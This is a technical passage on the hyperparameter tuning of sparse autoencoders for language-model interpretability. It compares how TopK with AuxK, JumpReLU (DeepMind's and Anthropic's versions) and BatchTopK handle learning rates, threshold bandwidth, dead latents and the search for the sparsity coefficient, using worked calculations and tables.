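For their comparison at an L0 of 128, Gao and colleagues interpolated between the baseline points along straight lines on logarithmic axes. If an L1 SAE has an error of 0.40 at an L0 of 80 and another has an error of 0.30 at an L0 of 200, the estimate for 128 is

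$$\exp\!\left(\ln 0.40 + \frac{\ln(128/80)}{\ln(200/80)}\,\ln\frac{0.30}{0.40}\right) \approx 0.345 .$$

Interpolating on linear axes would give 0.360, which is 4% higher and less favorable to the baseline. Logarithmic axes are probably the better choice, because error is nearly a straight line on them in the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their TopK SAEs on GPT-4. With that formula, interpolating between points a factor of ten apart in L0 would be off by less than 0.2%. If the baselines' curves are similarly straight, interpolation added little error to their results. Noise in the individual runs is a bigger concern.

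Researchers can also set an exact L0 after training, even for an L1 SAE. Gao and colleagues replaced the activation function of trained ReLU SAEs with TopK and found that training with a weak penalty and then cutting the number of active latents sometimes worked better than training with a stronger penalty. An SAE with 300 active latents could thus become one with exactly 128. This weakens the case that a team needs TopK training to hit a target L0, though this method can only lower L0.

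An SAE trained with TopK is less flexible in the other direction. Its reconstructions improve a little if it uses slightly more than k latents, then get substantially worse as the number rises further. Gao and colleagues found a remedy in Multi-TopK, which adds together the losses at two values of k:

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k).$$

The resulting SAE works at any number of active latents but does slightly worse at k itself. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) trains one SAE to reconstruct well at many sparsity levels up to 128. Computing the loss at every eighth level worked as well as computing it at every level, but every 64th was significantly worse. A training step took almost exactly as long as with ordinary TopK.

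This kind of training can produce a five-point curve from one run instead of five, which TopK alone can't do. It suits a team that wants a single SAE with adjustable sparsity. The curve is less useful for comparing methods, because SAEs trained separately for each L0 might do better at some of the points.

### The learning rate

TopK does not remove the sweep over learning rates. Gao and colleagues plot the results of seven learning rates at each of six dictionary sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, along with the number of tokens each of the 42 runs needed to converge. Each run needed between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens, and together they needed about 95 billion.

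That is less than two of the ReLU baseline runs, if those took 51.2 billion tokens each. The comparison favors TopK, because the baselines trained for a fixed number of epochs while the TopK figures count tokens only up to convergence. A team using L1 could also have stopped its runs early, so the difference in tokens reflects the stopping rule more than the activation function. The comparison still suggests that a learning-rate sweep on small SAEs takes a manageable amount of compute.

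The small runs are useful for larger SAEs because the learning rate followed a simple trend. The largest rate at which training converged fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of latents:

$$\eta_{max} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}} .$$

An SAE with four times as many latents needs about half the learning rate. Extending the trend from 65,536 latents to 16 million, a factor of about 250, gives a rate about 16 times lower. Gao and colleagues extrapolated this way instead of sweeping learning rates at full size, much as Anthropic did for its L1 SAEs. This reduction in tuning comes from the scaling law, so it is available with either TopK or L1.

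Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors in the exponent. If the true exponent were 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.5, the predicted learning rate for 16 million latents would be off by a factor of about 1.7. That error would probably be tolerable, since neighboring values in the ReLU grid differ by a factor of two. But the fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the sweeps used widely spaced learning rates. The trend also has to match the stopping rule, because the best learning rates for convergence and for a fixed compute budget differ by a factor of four.

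A team that trains SAEs on many layers may not need a separate learning-rate sweep for each one. In GPT-2 small, the best learning rate stayed within a factor of two across layers and locations. Earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge, however, so the right training length may not carry over between layers even when the learning rate does.

TopK makes this sweep somewhat simpler than it is for L1, because changing the learning rate can't shift L0. The best learning rate might still depend on k. Gao and colleagues averaged their learning-rate trends over several values of k, which gives a usable default but hides any such dependence.

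### AuxK and the smaller settings

TopK makes dead latents a more pressing problem, because a latent outside the top k adds nothing to the reconstruction and receives no gradient from the main loss. If a latent's scores are always too low, the main loss can't raise them. To counter this, Gao and colleagues initialize each latent's encoder and decoder to point in the same direction, which requires no tuning, and add an auxiliary loss called AuxK.

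AuxK gives dead latents the job of reconstructing whatever the live ones missed. For each token, it takes the error that the live latents left, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and selects the $k_{aux}$ dead latents with the highest scores. The decoder turns these into an estimate of the error, $\hat{e}$, and training lowers

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert_2^2 .$$

The dead latents now receive a gradient and can move towards directions that the SAE doesn't yet cover. Gao and colleagues found that most of their SAEs had almost no dead latents at the end of training, but 7% of the latents were dead in the SAE with 16 million.

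AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute of a training step because the encoder has already calculated the dead latents' scores, which is the most compute-intensive part of the step. Over four learning-rate runs, the extra compute equals 0.4 of a run, less than the two runs that TopK saved in the more careful comparison with L1. Training time can rise by more than the compute does. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) found that a straightforward implementation of the auxiliary loss used much more memory than another addition with the same theoretical compute, and took slightly longer to train.

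Results without AuxK show how much TopK depends on it at large sizes. Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK SAEs without any auxiliary loss. With 4,096 latents on the small model Pythia-70M, 2% to 14% of latents were dead. With 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, 80% to 88% were dead, leaving only about 16,000 alive in the worst case, k = 32. They describe this as a failure of TopK and similar methods at scale, but they left out the main remedy that TopK's developers recommend. Their own L1-based method also had 39% to 55% dead latents on Llama and reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK.

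AuxK adds three settings: the cutoff for calling a latent dead, the number of dead latents to use, and the weight α. The L1 baselines had comparable settings, since they restarted dead latents at intervals that also had to be chosen. TopK therefore replaced one set of choices about dead latents with another, and most of the remaining settings did not need precise tuning.

| Setting | Usual choice | Reported sensitivity |
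|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Swept on small SAEs, then extrapolated | High; depends on SAE size and stopping rule |
| Dead latents used by AuxK ($k_{aux}$) | A power of two near half the size of the activation | Fairly low |
| Weight of AuxK (α) | 1/32 | Fairly low |
| Cutoff for dead latents | 10 million tokens | Not stated |
| Adam's ε | 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Low once small enough |
| Adam's two averaging rates | 0.9 and 0.999 | No major benefit from tuning |
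| Coefficient for weight averaging | 0.999 | No substantial benefit from tuning |
| Batch size | 131,072 tokens | High for a fixed compute budget, low at convergence |
| k | Varied | Changes both the error and what the latents represent |

Adam's ε is a small number that the optimizer adds to the denominator when it divides each gradient by the gradient's recent size. With very large batches, gradients can become so small that an ordinary ε outweighs them and slows learning. Gao and colleagues fixed this by making ε tiny, and found that its exact value then made little difference. Averaging the weights over recent steps made the remaining tuning slightly easier by allowing somewhat higher learning rates. Only the GPT-4 runs needed gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update.

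These findings support the claim that TopK is easy to tune, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Gao and colleagues show training results for different batch sizes and starting weights, but for α, $k_{aux}$ and ε they only report their experience. They also describe the AuxK settings as "not extremely sensitive", which leaves room for some benefit from tuning. The paper doesn't count the runs it took to learn that these settings hardly matter.

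Later teams could skip those runs. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) kept the same α and ε throughout its experiments on image models. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, followed the rule for $k_{aux}$ and notes that setting k directly means "no autotuning is required" to reach a target L0. Copying defaults like this is probably TopK's largest practical saving. Unlike a published λ, a published k gives the same L0 on any model or layer.

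### Latents that keep losing the selection

AuxK helps only latents that have stopped firing altogether. A latent can also fire on some inputs but miss others that it should respond to, because other latents have larger activations and fill the top k. Bal calls this competitive inertness and looked for it in a toy model that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of the features well. The TopK SAEs had 128 latents and a simplified version of AuxK. For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent with the most similar decoder direction, presented the feature on its own, and checked whether the latent fired. Two of the 22 latents never fired with k = 4, and 17 never fired with k = 13.

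The figure of 17 needs caution because Bal's abstract and detailed results disagree. The abstract says these features passed the usual test of recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 between the feature and the latent's direction, but the detailed results identify only one of the 17 as passing. When Bal retrained the k = 13 SAE with fully deterministic code, 18 features passed and only 3 of their latents never fired. Those three failed for a reason other than losing the competition. In each case, two features pointed in opposite directions and shared one latent, which could fire for only one of them. A fourth latent, which seemed to be losing the competition, failed to fire on a Windows version of the software but was not among the failures on Linux. The evidence that TopK selection causes this problem is therefore thin, and it comes entirely from a toy model.

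The same experiments show more clearly the risk of using reconstruction error to choose k. Inputs had 1.6 active features on average, so k = 13 allowed far more latents than necessary. The SAEs with k = 13 had about 1/34 the error of those with k = 4, but they recovered only 11% of the well-represented features, while the SAEs with k = 4 recovered all of them. The L1 SAEs followed a similar pattern, with recovery rising from 15% at the weakest penalty to 77% at the strongest, so choosing the sparsity level by reconstruction error would have been a mistake with either method.

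## JumpReLU: tuning the initial threshold and the gradient bandwidth

JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and directly penalize the number of active latents. L0 is still controlled indirectly, through a sparsity coefficient λ. The method also adds two settings, the thresholds' initial value and the bandwidth, which is the width of the window used to estimate each threshold's gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who developed the method at Google DeepMind, found that a single value for both settings worked across many of their own SAEs. Several later projects used very different values or changed the training method.

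### A threshold for each latent

The encoder computes a score $\pi_i(x)$ for latent $i$, and JumpReLU keeps the score only if it exceeds the latent's threshold $\theta_i$:

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases}\pi_i(x) & \text{if } \pi_i(x) > \theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, JumpReLU sets a score of 0.3 to zero and leaves a score of 0.7 unchanged. An ordinary ReLU SAE could remove the 0.3 by lowering the latent's bias by 0.3, but this would also reduce the 0.7 to 0.4. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

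The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 ,$$

where $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. Each one adds λ to the loss however large its value, so the penalty doesn't cause shrinkage.

This loss gives the thresholds no gradient. Suppose a latent has scores of 0.20, 0.47, 0.52 and 0.90 on four tokens, and its threshold is 0.50. Raising the threshold to 0.51 changes nothing, because the latent stays active on the same two tokens. Raising it to 0.53 switches the latent off for the third token, and the loss jumps. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so ordinary gradient descent would never move the threshold.

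The count of active latents gives the encoder and decoder no gradient either, so DeepMind's method trains them only to reconstruct the activations. The sparsity penalty changes only the thresholds, and if they don't move, raising λ can't make the SAE sparser.

### Deriving a substitute gradient

The loss on a fixed set of tokens changes in jumps, but the average over all possible tokens changes smoothly. The derivative of that average follows from asking what happens when $\theta_i$ rises by a small amount $\delta$:

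1. Latent $i$ switches off for tokens with scores between $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i+\delta$. These make up a share of about $p_i(\theta_i)\,\delta$ of all tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability density of the latent's scores.
2. Each of these tokens now has one fewer active latent, which lowers its loss by λ.
3. Each reconstruction also loses the latent's contribution, $\theta_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction. This raises the squared error by about $I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$. The estimate is too low for tokens just above the threshold and too high for those just below it, but these errors cancel on average.

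Dividing the total change by $\delta$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i} = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[I_i(x)\mid\pi_i(x)=\theta_i]-\lambda\bigr)\,p_i(\theta_i).$$

If a latent that barely passes its threshold reduces the error by less than λ, the derivative is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold. The threshold settles where the reduction in error equals λ. When an activation lies along one decoder direction of length 1 and the latent reconstructs it exactly, a latent with value θ removes a squared error of θ², so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Making the activations ten times larger therefore requires thresholds ten times higher and a λ one hundred times larger. With an L1 penalty, λ would have to be only ten times larger.

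Training has to estimate this derivative from a batch of tokens, and almost no token has a score exactly equal to the threshold. DeepMind's solution is kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate a density by counting the samples close to a point. For a batch of $N$ tokens with activations $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}\frac{I_i(x_\alpha)-\lambda}{\varepsilon}\;K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha)-\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

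The kernel $K$ equals 1 when its argument is between −1/2 and 1/2, and 0 otherwise. It selects the tokens whose scores fall in a window of width ε centred on the threshold. This ε is the bandwidth and is unrelated to the ε in the Adam optimizer.

On the four tokens above, a bandwidth of 0.1 gives a window from 0.45 to 0.55, which contains the scores 0.47 and 0.52. Let λ be 0.30, and let each activation lie entirely along the latent's direction with a strength equal to its score. The latent is active for the score of 0.52 and reconstructs the activation perfectly, so $I$ is 0. It is inactive for the score of 0.47, which leaves an error of 0.47 and makes $I = 2\times0.5\times0.47 = 0.47$. The estimated derivative is

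$$\frac{(0.47-0.30)+(0-0.30)}{4\times0.1} = -0.325,$$

and training raises the threshold. This is the right direction, because the threshold should settle at $\sqrt{0.30}\approx0.55$.

A straight-through estimator can compute this without a separate procedure. The forward pass uses the real thresholds, while the backward pass replaces the missing derivatives with respect to θ by $-\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}K$ for the JumpReLU function and $-\frac{1}{\varepsilon}K$ for the count of active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that applying the chain rule with these substitutes gives exactly the batch average above.

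### How wide the window should be

The number of tokens that inform one update of a threshold is about

$$n \approx N\,\varepsilon\,p_i(\theta_i).$$

DeepMind used batches of 4,096 tokens and a bandwidth of 0.001. If the density of a feature's pre-activations at the threshold is 5, about $4{,}096\times0.001\times5\approx20$ tokens per batch contribute to the estimate of the threshold's gradient. With a bandwidth ten times smaller, only about 2 tokens contribute, and the estimate becomes very noisy.

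A wide window instead biases the estimate, because it includes scores far from the threshold. In the example with one direction, if scores are evenly spread across the window, the estimated benefit of keeping the latent is $\theta^2-\theta\varepsilon/4$ instead of $\theta^2$. It is too low by a fraction $\varepsilon/(4\theta)$, so the threshold ends up too high. The last column below gives this fraction for a threshold of 0.02.

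| Bandwidth ε | Tokens in the window | Random error in that count | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 20 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 0.01 | 205 | 7% | 12.5% |

Lieberum and colleagues observed both problems when they tuned the bandwidth for Gemma Scope. Large values gave SAEs that were suitably sparse but reconstructed less accurately than they could have. With small values, the thresholds failed to train and the SAEs never became sparse.

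A density of 5 is probably too high for most latents, since it implies that 0.5% of all tokens have scores inside a window only 0.001 wide. In the discussion under *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, DeepMind's announcement of the method, Rajamanoharan wrote that hardly any activations fall inside the window at these settings, even for the most frequent latents. If a latent fires on one token in 1,000, with values spread evenly over a range of 0.2, its density is 0.005 and its threshold gets one useful token every 49 batches.

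Such a threshold can still train over a long run. DeepMind trained each SAE on 8 billion tokens, of which about 40,000 would fall inside this latent's window. That total depends on the number of tokens, the bandwidth and the density, but not on the batch size. This fits Rajamanoharan's report that larger batches did not particularly help for the same number of training tokens.

He also suspected that a single bandwidth is too narrow for some latents and too wide for others. A separate bandwidth for each latent might work better, but it would need a reliable way to adapt during training. The paper also suggests borrowing methods from the statistics literature that choose a bandwidth automatically. Either approach could remove a sweep if it didn't need tuning of its own.

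### What DeepMind tuned

Rajamanoharan and colleagues swept the bandwidth and settled on 0.001, which they also used as the starting value of every threshold. They rescaled the activations to have a mean squared length of 1 and raised λ linearly from zero over the first 10,000 steps. They report that this bandwidth and starting threshold worked for models ranging from a single-layer model to Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues describe bandwidth sweeps over several layers and sites (locations within a layer, such as the output of its attention heads). Neither account of the sweeps gives the values tried or the number of runs.

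Some other choices mattered little. The DeepMind team compared the rectangular kernel with triangular, Gaussian and Epanechnikov (parabola-shaped) kernels in SAEs trained on 2 billion tokens from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The sparsity–reconstruction curves were similar. Reducing the momentum in Adam helped slightly, and subtracting a learned bias before the encoder had either no effect or a small benefit. Later teams can skip some of these runs because DeepMind has already done them.

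The paper's efficiency argument is about the finished run. JumpReLU avoids TopK's partial sort and needs no auxiliary loss, and the SAEs had few dead latents without one. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues list the bandwidth and the initial threshold among the method's limitations, as new hyperparameters "that require selecting". JumpReLU has these two settings and λ, but doesn't need the three that TopK with AuxK has for dead latents.

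The paper gives no step times for JumpReLU and TopK, so it is hard to say how much extra tuning would cancel out JumpReLU's saving. If JumpReLU saved 10% of the compute in each run, about what AuxK adds to a TopK step, ten runs would save the compute of one. A single failed run would then outweigh the saving for a team training one SAE, but a team training hundreds with the same settings could run a substantial sweep and still use less compute overall.

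The team also still has to choose λ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a different penalty that lets a team target a chosen L0 instead of searching for the λ that produces it, but the bandwidth and initial threshold still have to be tuned.

### Testing whether the settings transfer

Rajamanoharan and colleagues say their defaults transfer "quite reliably" to other models, sites and layers if the activations are normalized. The largest example is Gemma Scope, where Lieberum and colleagues used the same bandwidth and learning rate for every SAE, across dictionaries of 16,384 to about 1 million latents and language models of three sizes. Normalization was important because the length of the raw activations varied by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. However, the language models all belong to the same family, and the SAEs came from the same laboratory and code.

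O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on medical text instead of general text, again using Gemma 2 language models. They kept DeepMind's bandwidth of 0.001, normalization and learning rate, halved the batch size to 2,048, and used a loss with a target L0. Their SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs did. This shows that the same bandwidth can work with different text and a much shorter run of 49 million tokens, but not that it was the best choice, since the SAEs also differed in their training data.

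The λ warm-up had to be adjusted to the length of the run. DeepMind warmed up λ over 10,000 steps, about 0.5% of a run on 8 billion tokens. The medical runs had only about 24,000 steps, so the same warm-up would have taken up 42% of training. O'Neill and colleagues reduced it to 5,000 steps, or 21%.

The synthetic-data benchmark *SynthSAEBench* sets both the bandwidth and the initial threshold to 1.0, which is 1,000 times DeepMind's value. The researchers tuned these settings to improve performance on their data, and the resulting SAEs performed well with few dead latents. Part of the difference comes from units. The synthetic activations have an average length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5, so their root-mean-square length is about 28.4. DeepMind's 0.001 corresponds to roughly 0.028 on this scale, so the benchmark's value is still about 35 times larger.

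The distribution of scores may explain much of the remaining difference. In 768 dimensions, the random overlap between an activation of length 28 and any given direction has a standard deviation of about 1. Features that are present typically have strengths of 4 to 5, so a sensible threshold might be 2.5. If the overlaps are normally distributed, their density at 2.5 is about 0.018. A batch of 1,024 tokens then has about 18 in a window of width 1.0 around the threshold, but a window of width 0.028 contains only about one token every two batches. With so few tokens, the gradient estimate could be poor even if the settings were rescaled correctly, although this calculation ignores correlations between features.

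The benchmark may also have needed a wider window because its runs were shorter. Its SAEs trained on 200 million samples, a fortieth of DeepMind's 8 billion, so a window 35 times wider gives each threshold nearly the same number of useful samples at a given density. But a short run doesn't always need a wide window, since the medical SAEs combined a narrow one with even less data and still reconstructed well.

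Units also matter for users of SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs. The library's guide, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, includes an example of DeepMind's method with the bandwidth and initial threshold both set to 0.01. The example scales its 1,024-entry activations to an average length of $\sqrt{1{,}024}=32$, so 0.01 is only about 0.0003 in DeepMind's units.

| Training setup | Typical activation length | Bandwidth as set | Bandwidth at length 1 |
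|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 28.4 | 1.0 | 0.035 |
| SAELens example of DeepMind's method | 32 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

The SAELens example would need a bandwidth of 0.032 to match DeepMind's. Its current window contains about a third as many tokens as DeepMind's at the same batch size. The *SynthSAEBench* window is about 110 times wider than the SAELens window. A user who copies a bandwidth without checking the normalization could easily end up with thresholds that barely move.

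### Why a bad run can take a billion tokens to recognise

The SAELens guide recommends JumpReLU as a state-of-the-art method but warns that it may be trickier to train than BatchTopK. For DeepMind's version, Decode Research recommends training on at least 2 billion tokens. The guide's sample run for an L1 SAE uses about 123 million, roughly a sixteenth of that minimum. If L0 hasn't fallen by the end of training, the guide suggests increasing the bandwidth and possibly the initial threshold.

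The informal 2025 post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports the same problem. With DeepMind's version, L0 hardly fell for most of the run, and raising λ seemed to have no effect until about 1 billion tokens. The author had never got this version to work in a toy model.

A rough calculation shows why progress could be so slow. DeepMind's code trains the logarithm of the threshold, and Adam rescales gradients so that a steady gradient moves a parameter by about the learning rate at each step. The SAELens example of DeepMind's method starts the thresholds at 0.01 and sets λ to 5. If the right value for a threshold is near $\sqrt{5}\approx2.2$, as in the example with one direction, its logarithm has to rise by 5.4. At the learning rate of 0.00005 from the guide's sample run, this takes at least 108,000 steps, or 440 million tokens in batches of 4,096 tokens.

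The threshold takes longer to move if many batches have no tokens in the window. Adam partly compensates by taking larger steps when there is a gradient, but if only one batch in 50 has one, the average speed still falls by a factor of about seven, and the move takes about 3 billion tokens. These figures are only a rough guide, because real latents overlap and the density changes as the threshold moves. Users report 1 to 2 billion tokens, which is between the two figures.

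This would also explain why raising λ appears to have no effect. Once λ is large enough for the threshold to rise, a larger value mostly makes the gradients bigger, and Adam rescales them. A wider window helps because more batches provide a gradient. A higher initial threshold helps because it has less far to rise, and starting at 1.0 instead of 0.01 would cut the minimum from 440 million tokens to about 66 million.

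When thresholds change slowly, a sweep over λ takes many more tokens because the team can't reject bad values early. Suppose it tries five values with runs of 2 billion tokens and keeps one. If the team could identify the four unsuitable values from L0 after 10% of a run, the sweep would take 2.8 billion tokens. If it has to wait for 1 billion tokens to reject each one, the sweep takes 6 billion. The team could also mistake a run that fails because of the bandwidth for one where λ is too small, and might waste further runs changing the wrong setting.

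The evidence for these difficulties comes mainly from users' experience, and the medical SAEs are a counterexample, since they trained on far fewer than a billion tokens. Poorly chosen settings may explain some of the failures. The post accompanied a paper by two researchers who later created *SynthSAEBench*. In that benchmark, DeepMind's version did work on synthetic data with both settings at 1.0. The benchmark also adjusted λ automatically, so the larger values may not be the only reason it worked.

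### Anthropic's changes

In January 2025 Anthropic published a modified recipe in its informal *Circuits Updates*. It replaces the exact count of active latents with

$$\lambda\sum_i\tanh\bigl(4\,f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{dec,i}\rVert_2\bigr).$$

The tanh function rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. When a decoder column has length 1, a latent with a value of 0.1 counts as 0.38 of an active latent, and one at 0.5 counts as 0.96. The penalty is therefore close to a count of active latents, except for the weakest ones, but it still provides a gradient for latent values. Anthropic had found earlier that a tanh penalty improved the balance between L0 and error but also produced latents that fire on a large share of tokens. DeepMind's JumpReLU SAEs had some of these too, though fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens.

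Anthropic also lets the substitute gradient reach all the SAE's weights. The encoder can then learn to lower a latent's score when the latent reduces reconstruction error by less than its penalty adds to the loss, so sparsity no longer depends on the thresholds alone. DeepMind had tried substitute gradients for the other parameters too, but Rajamanoharan reported that this worked less well than using them only for the thresholds. The two teams used different penalties and bandwidths, so both results could be right.

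Anthropic's recipe uses a bandwidth of 2, with activations scaled as in its April 2024 notes. For activations with 1,024 entries, this is about 0.063 in DeepMind's units, or 63 times DeepMind's value. Its batches, at 32,768 tokens, are also eight times as large. At the same density, each update would use about 500 times as many tokens. The rare latent that got one useful token every 49 batches would get about ten in every batch.

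Such a wide window should increase the systematic error, but perhaps not by much. Anthropic's suggested default λ of 20 would put the threshold near 4.5 in the example with one direction, where the formula $\varepsilon/(4\theta)$ gives an error of about 11%. That error is small enough to accept in exchange for a gradient in nearly every batch.

Anthropic makes three other changes. It raises λ gradually over the entire run, chooses the initial biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each token, and adds a small penalty on latents that stay below their thresholds. The penalty gives inactive latents a gradient, and the team found it extremely helpful for reducing dead latents. DeepMind's version had no such term, so the penalty brings back an auxiliary loss with its own coefficient.

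The initial threshold is unclear because two sources give different values. Anthropic's notes set the logarithm of the threshold to 0.1, which makes the threshold about 1.1. The SAELens example of Anthropic's method sets the threshold itself to 0.1, about an eleventh as high. If both versions train well, the method may tolerate a broad range of starting values, but neither source compares the two.

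According to the 2025 post, Anthropic's version was much easier to train. Changing λ changed L0, as it does with an L1 penalty, and training worked in toy models and without a huge number of tokens. On a layer of Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs also did better than BatchTopK at high L0 in a test of how well a few latents identify a concept. Decode Research also calls this version somewhat easier to train, although it has more hyperparameters. A method with more hyperparameters can therefore take fewer runs to tune if its defaults work over a wide range.

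Neither the post nor the SAELens guide reports how many runs the recipe saves, and Anthropic says it did not extensively test the individual changes. Finding out which ones matter would require training the full recipe and five variants, each leaving out one change: the wide window, the tanh penalty, the additional gradients, the penalty on inactive latents or the long warm-up. Each variant could shift L0, so a fair comparison would need several values of λ for all six. Three values would mean 18 runs.

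## BatchTopK and automatic controllers: reaching a target sparsity in one run

TopK guarantees a chosen L0 but makes every token use the same number of latents. JumpReLU lets the number vary, but its L0 depends on λ. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents and lets individual tokens differ. Another approach keeps the sparsity penalty and adjusts its strength during training until L0 reaches a target. Either method can save a team the extra runs needed to search for λ, though the team still has to choose the target.

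### Selecting latents across a batch

A BatchTopK SAE keeps the $n \times k$ highest scores across a whole batch of $n$ tokens and sets the rest to zero. The table shows a batch of three tokens with four latents and $k=2$, so the SAE keeps six scores.

| Token | Scores | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1, 2.2, 1.4, 0.9 | 3.1, 2.2 | 3.1, 2.2 |
| B | 1.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5 |
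| C | 2.6, 1.9, 1.7, 0.4 | 2.6, 1.9 | 2.6, 1.9, 1.7 |

TopK has to keep the weak 0.5 for token B and drop the 1.7 for token C. BatchTopK can drop the 0.5 and keep the 1.7 while still averaging two latents per token. Training is otherwise the same as for TopK, including the auxiliary loss for dead latents.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether the number of active latents in trained SAEs varies between tokens. It ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with few active latents were the start-of-text marker, which carries little information.

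Selecting across a batch causes a problem once training is over, because the latents that fire for a token depend on which other tokens happen to be in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the lowest surviving score over several batches:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\bigl[\min\{z_{i,j}(X) \mid z_{i,j}(X) > 0\}\bigr].$$

Here $z_{i,j}(X)$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $i$ of batch $X$. In the example, the lowest surviving score is 1.5. If the lowest surviving scores in two more batches were 1.3 and 1.4, the threshold would be the mean of the three, 1.4, and the SAE would then keep every score above 1.4. The result is a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents share one threshold.

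Estimating the threshold takes a few forward passes and no extra training run. The estimate should also be quite precise, because with $k=32$ and batches of 4,096 tokens, the cutoff lies just below the 131,072nd highest score, which is unlikely to vary much between batches. However, BatchTopK guarantees the target L0 only on the training batches. With a fixed threshold, L0 will be close to $k$ on similar text but may drift on text that produces higher or lower scores.

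### The comparison with TopK and JumpReLU

Bussmann and colleagues claim that BatchTopK lets users specify the average number of latents directly instead of tuning it through a "costly hyperparameter sweep". When they first described the method in a forum post, they had tried it in a single sweep on GPT-2 small and warned that the result might be a fluke. Their later paper uses the same GPT-2 small settings and adds JumpReLU SAEs and a second language model, Gemma 2 2B.

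| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Residual stream, layer 8 | Residual stream, layer 12 |
| Latents | 3,072 to 24,576 | 16,384 |
| k | 16, 32, 64 | 16, 32, 64 |
| Tokens per run | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| λ for JumpReLU at L0 of about 16, 32, 64 | 0.004, 0.0018, 0.0008 | 0.02, 0.005, 0.001 |

BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at every $k$ on both models. On GPT-2 small, it also did better than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels: its reconstructions had lower error and raised the language model's prediction loss less. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but it had lower prediction loss only at $k=16$. The abstract's description of BatchTopK and JumpReLU as comparable fits these results better than the introduction's statement that BatchTopK consistently outperforms both TopK and JumpReLU.

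The JumpReLU baseline may have performed worse than it could have. Bussmann and colleagues trained all three methods with a learning rate of 0.0003 and gave JumpReLU a bandwidth of 0.001, which DeepMind had used with a learning rate about a quarter as high and eight times as many tokens. The higher learning rate lets thresholds move faster, which may compensate for the shorter run, but Bussmann and colleagues don't report tuning either setting for JumpReLU or repeating runs with different random seeds.

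Bussmann and colleagues also didn't measure the compute needed for the sweep that BatchTopK avoids. They list the six values of λ that gave roughly the right L0, but not how many others they tried.

They do have a point about fair comparisons. They criticise the JumpReLU paper for picking the SAEs nearest to a desired L0 from a sweep, and so comparing SAEs with noticeably different sparsity. The criticism applies to the paper's interpretability study, for which Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the SAEs closest to 20, 75 and 150 active latents. It matters less for their reconstruction results, which they show as full curves.

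### How many runs a search for λ takes

The six published values allow a rough estimate. Suppose that, near the target, L0 follows a power law in λ:

$$L0 \approx A\,\lambda^{-s}.$$

Two pilot runs, with coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and resulting sparsities $L_1$ and $L_2$, determine the slope $s$. A third run then aims for the target $L^*$:

$$s = \frac{\ln(L_1/L_2)}{\ln(\lambda_2/\lambda_1)}, \qquad \lambda_3 = \lambda_2\left(\frac{L_2}{L^*}\right)^{1/s}.$$

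Assuming each JumpReLU SAE had exactly the L0 it was meant to match, the slope is about 0.86 on GPT-2 small and 0.46 on Gemma 2 2B, so a slope measured on one model can mislead on another. Multiplying λ by five reduces L0 from 64 to 16 on GPT-2 small, but only to 32 on Gemma 2 2B.

Within one model, the method works well. With the Gemma runs at L0 values of 64 and 16 as pilots, the formula recommends a λ of 0.0045 for an L0 of 32. Judging from the neighbouring points, this λ would give an L0 of about 34, which is 5% too high. Extrapolating is riskier. With the runs at 64 and 32 as pilots, the formula recommends a λ of 0.025 for an L0 of 16, which would give an L0 of about 14, or 11% too low. Both results would be close enough for most purposes.

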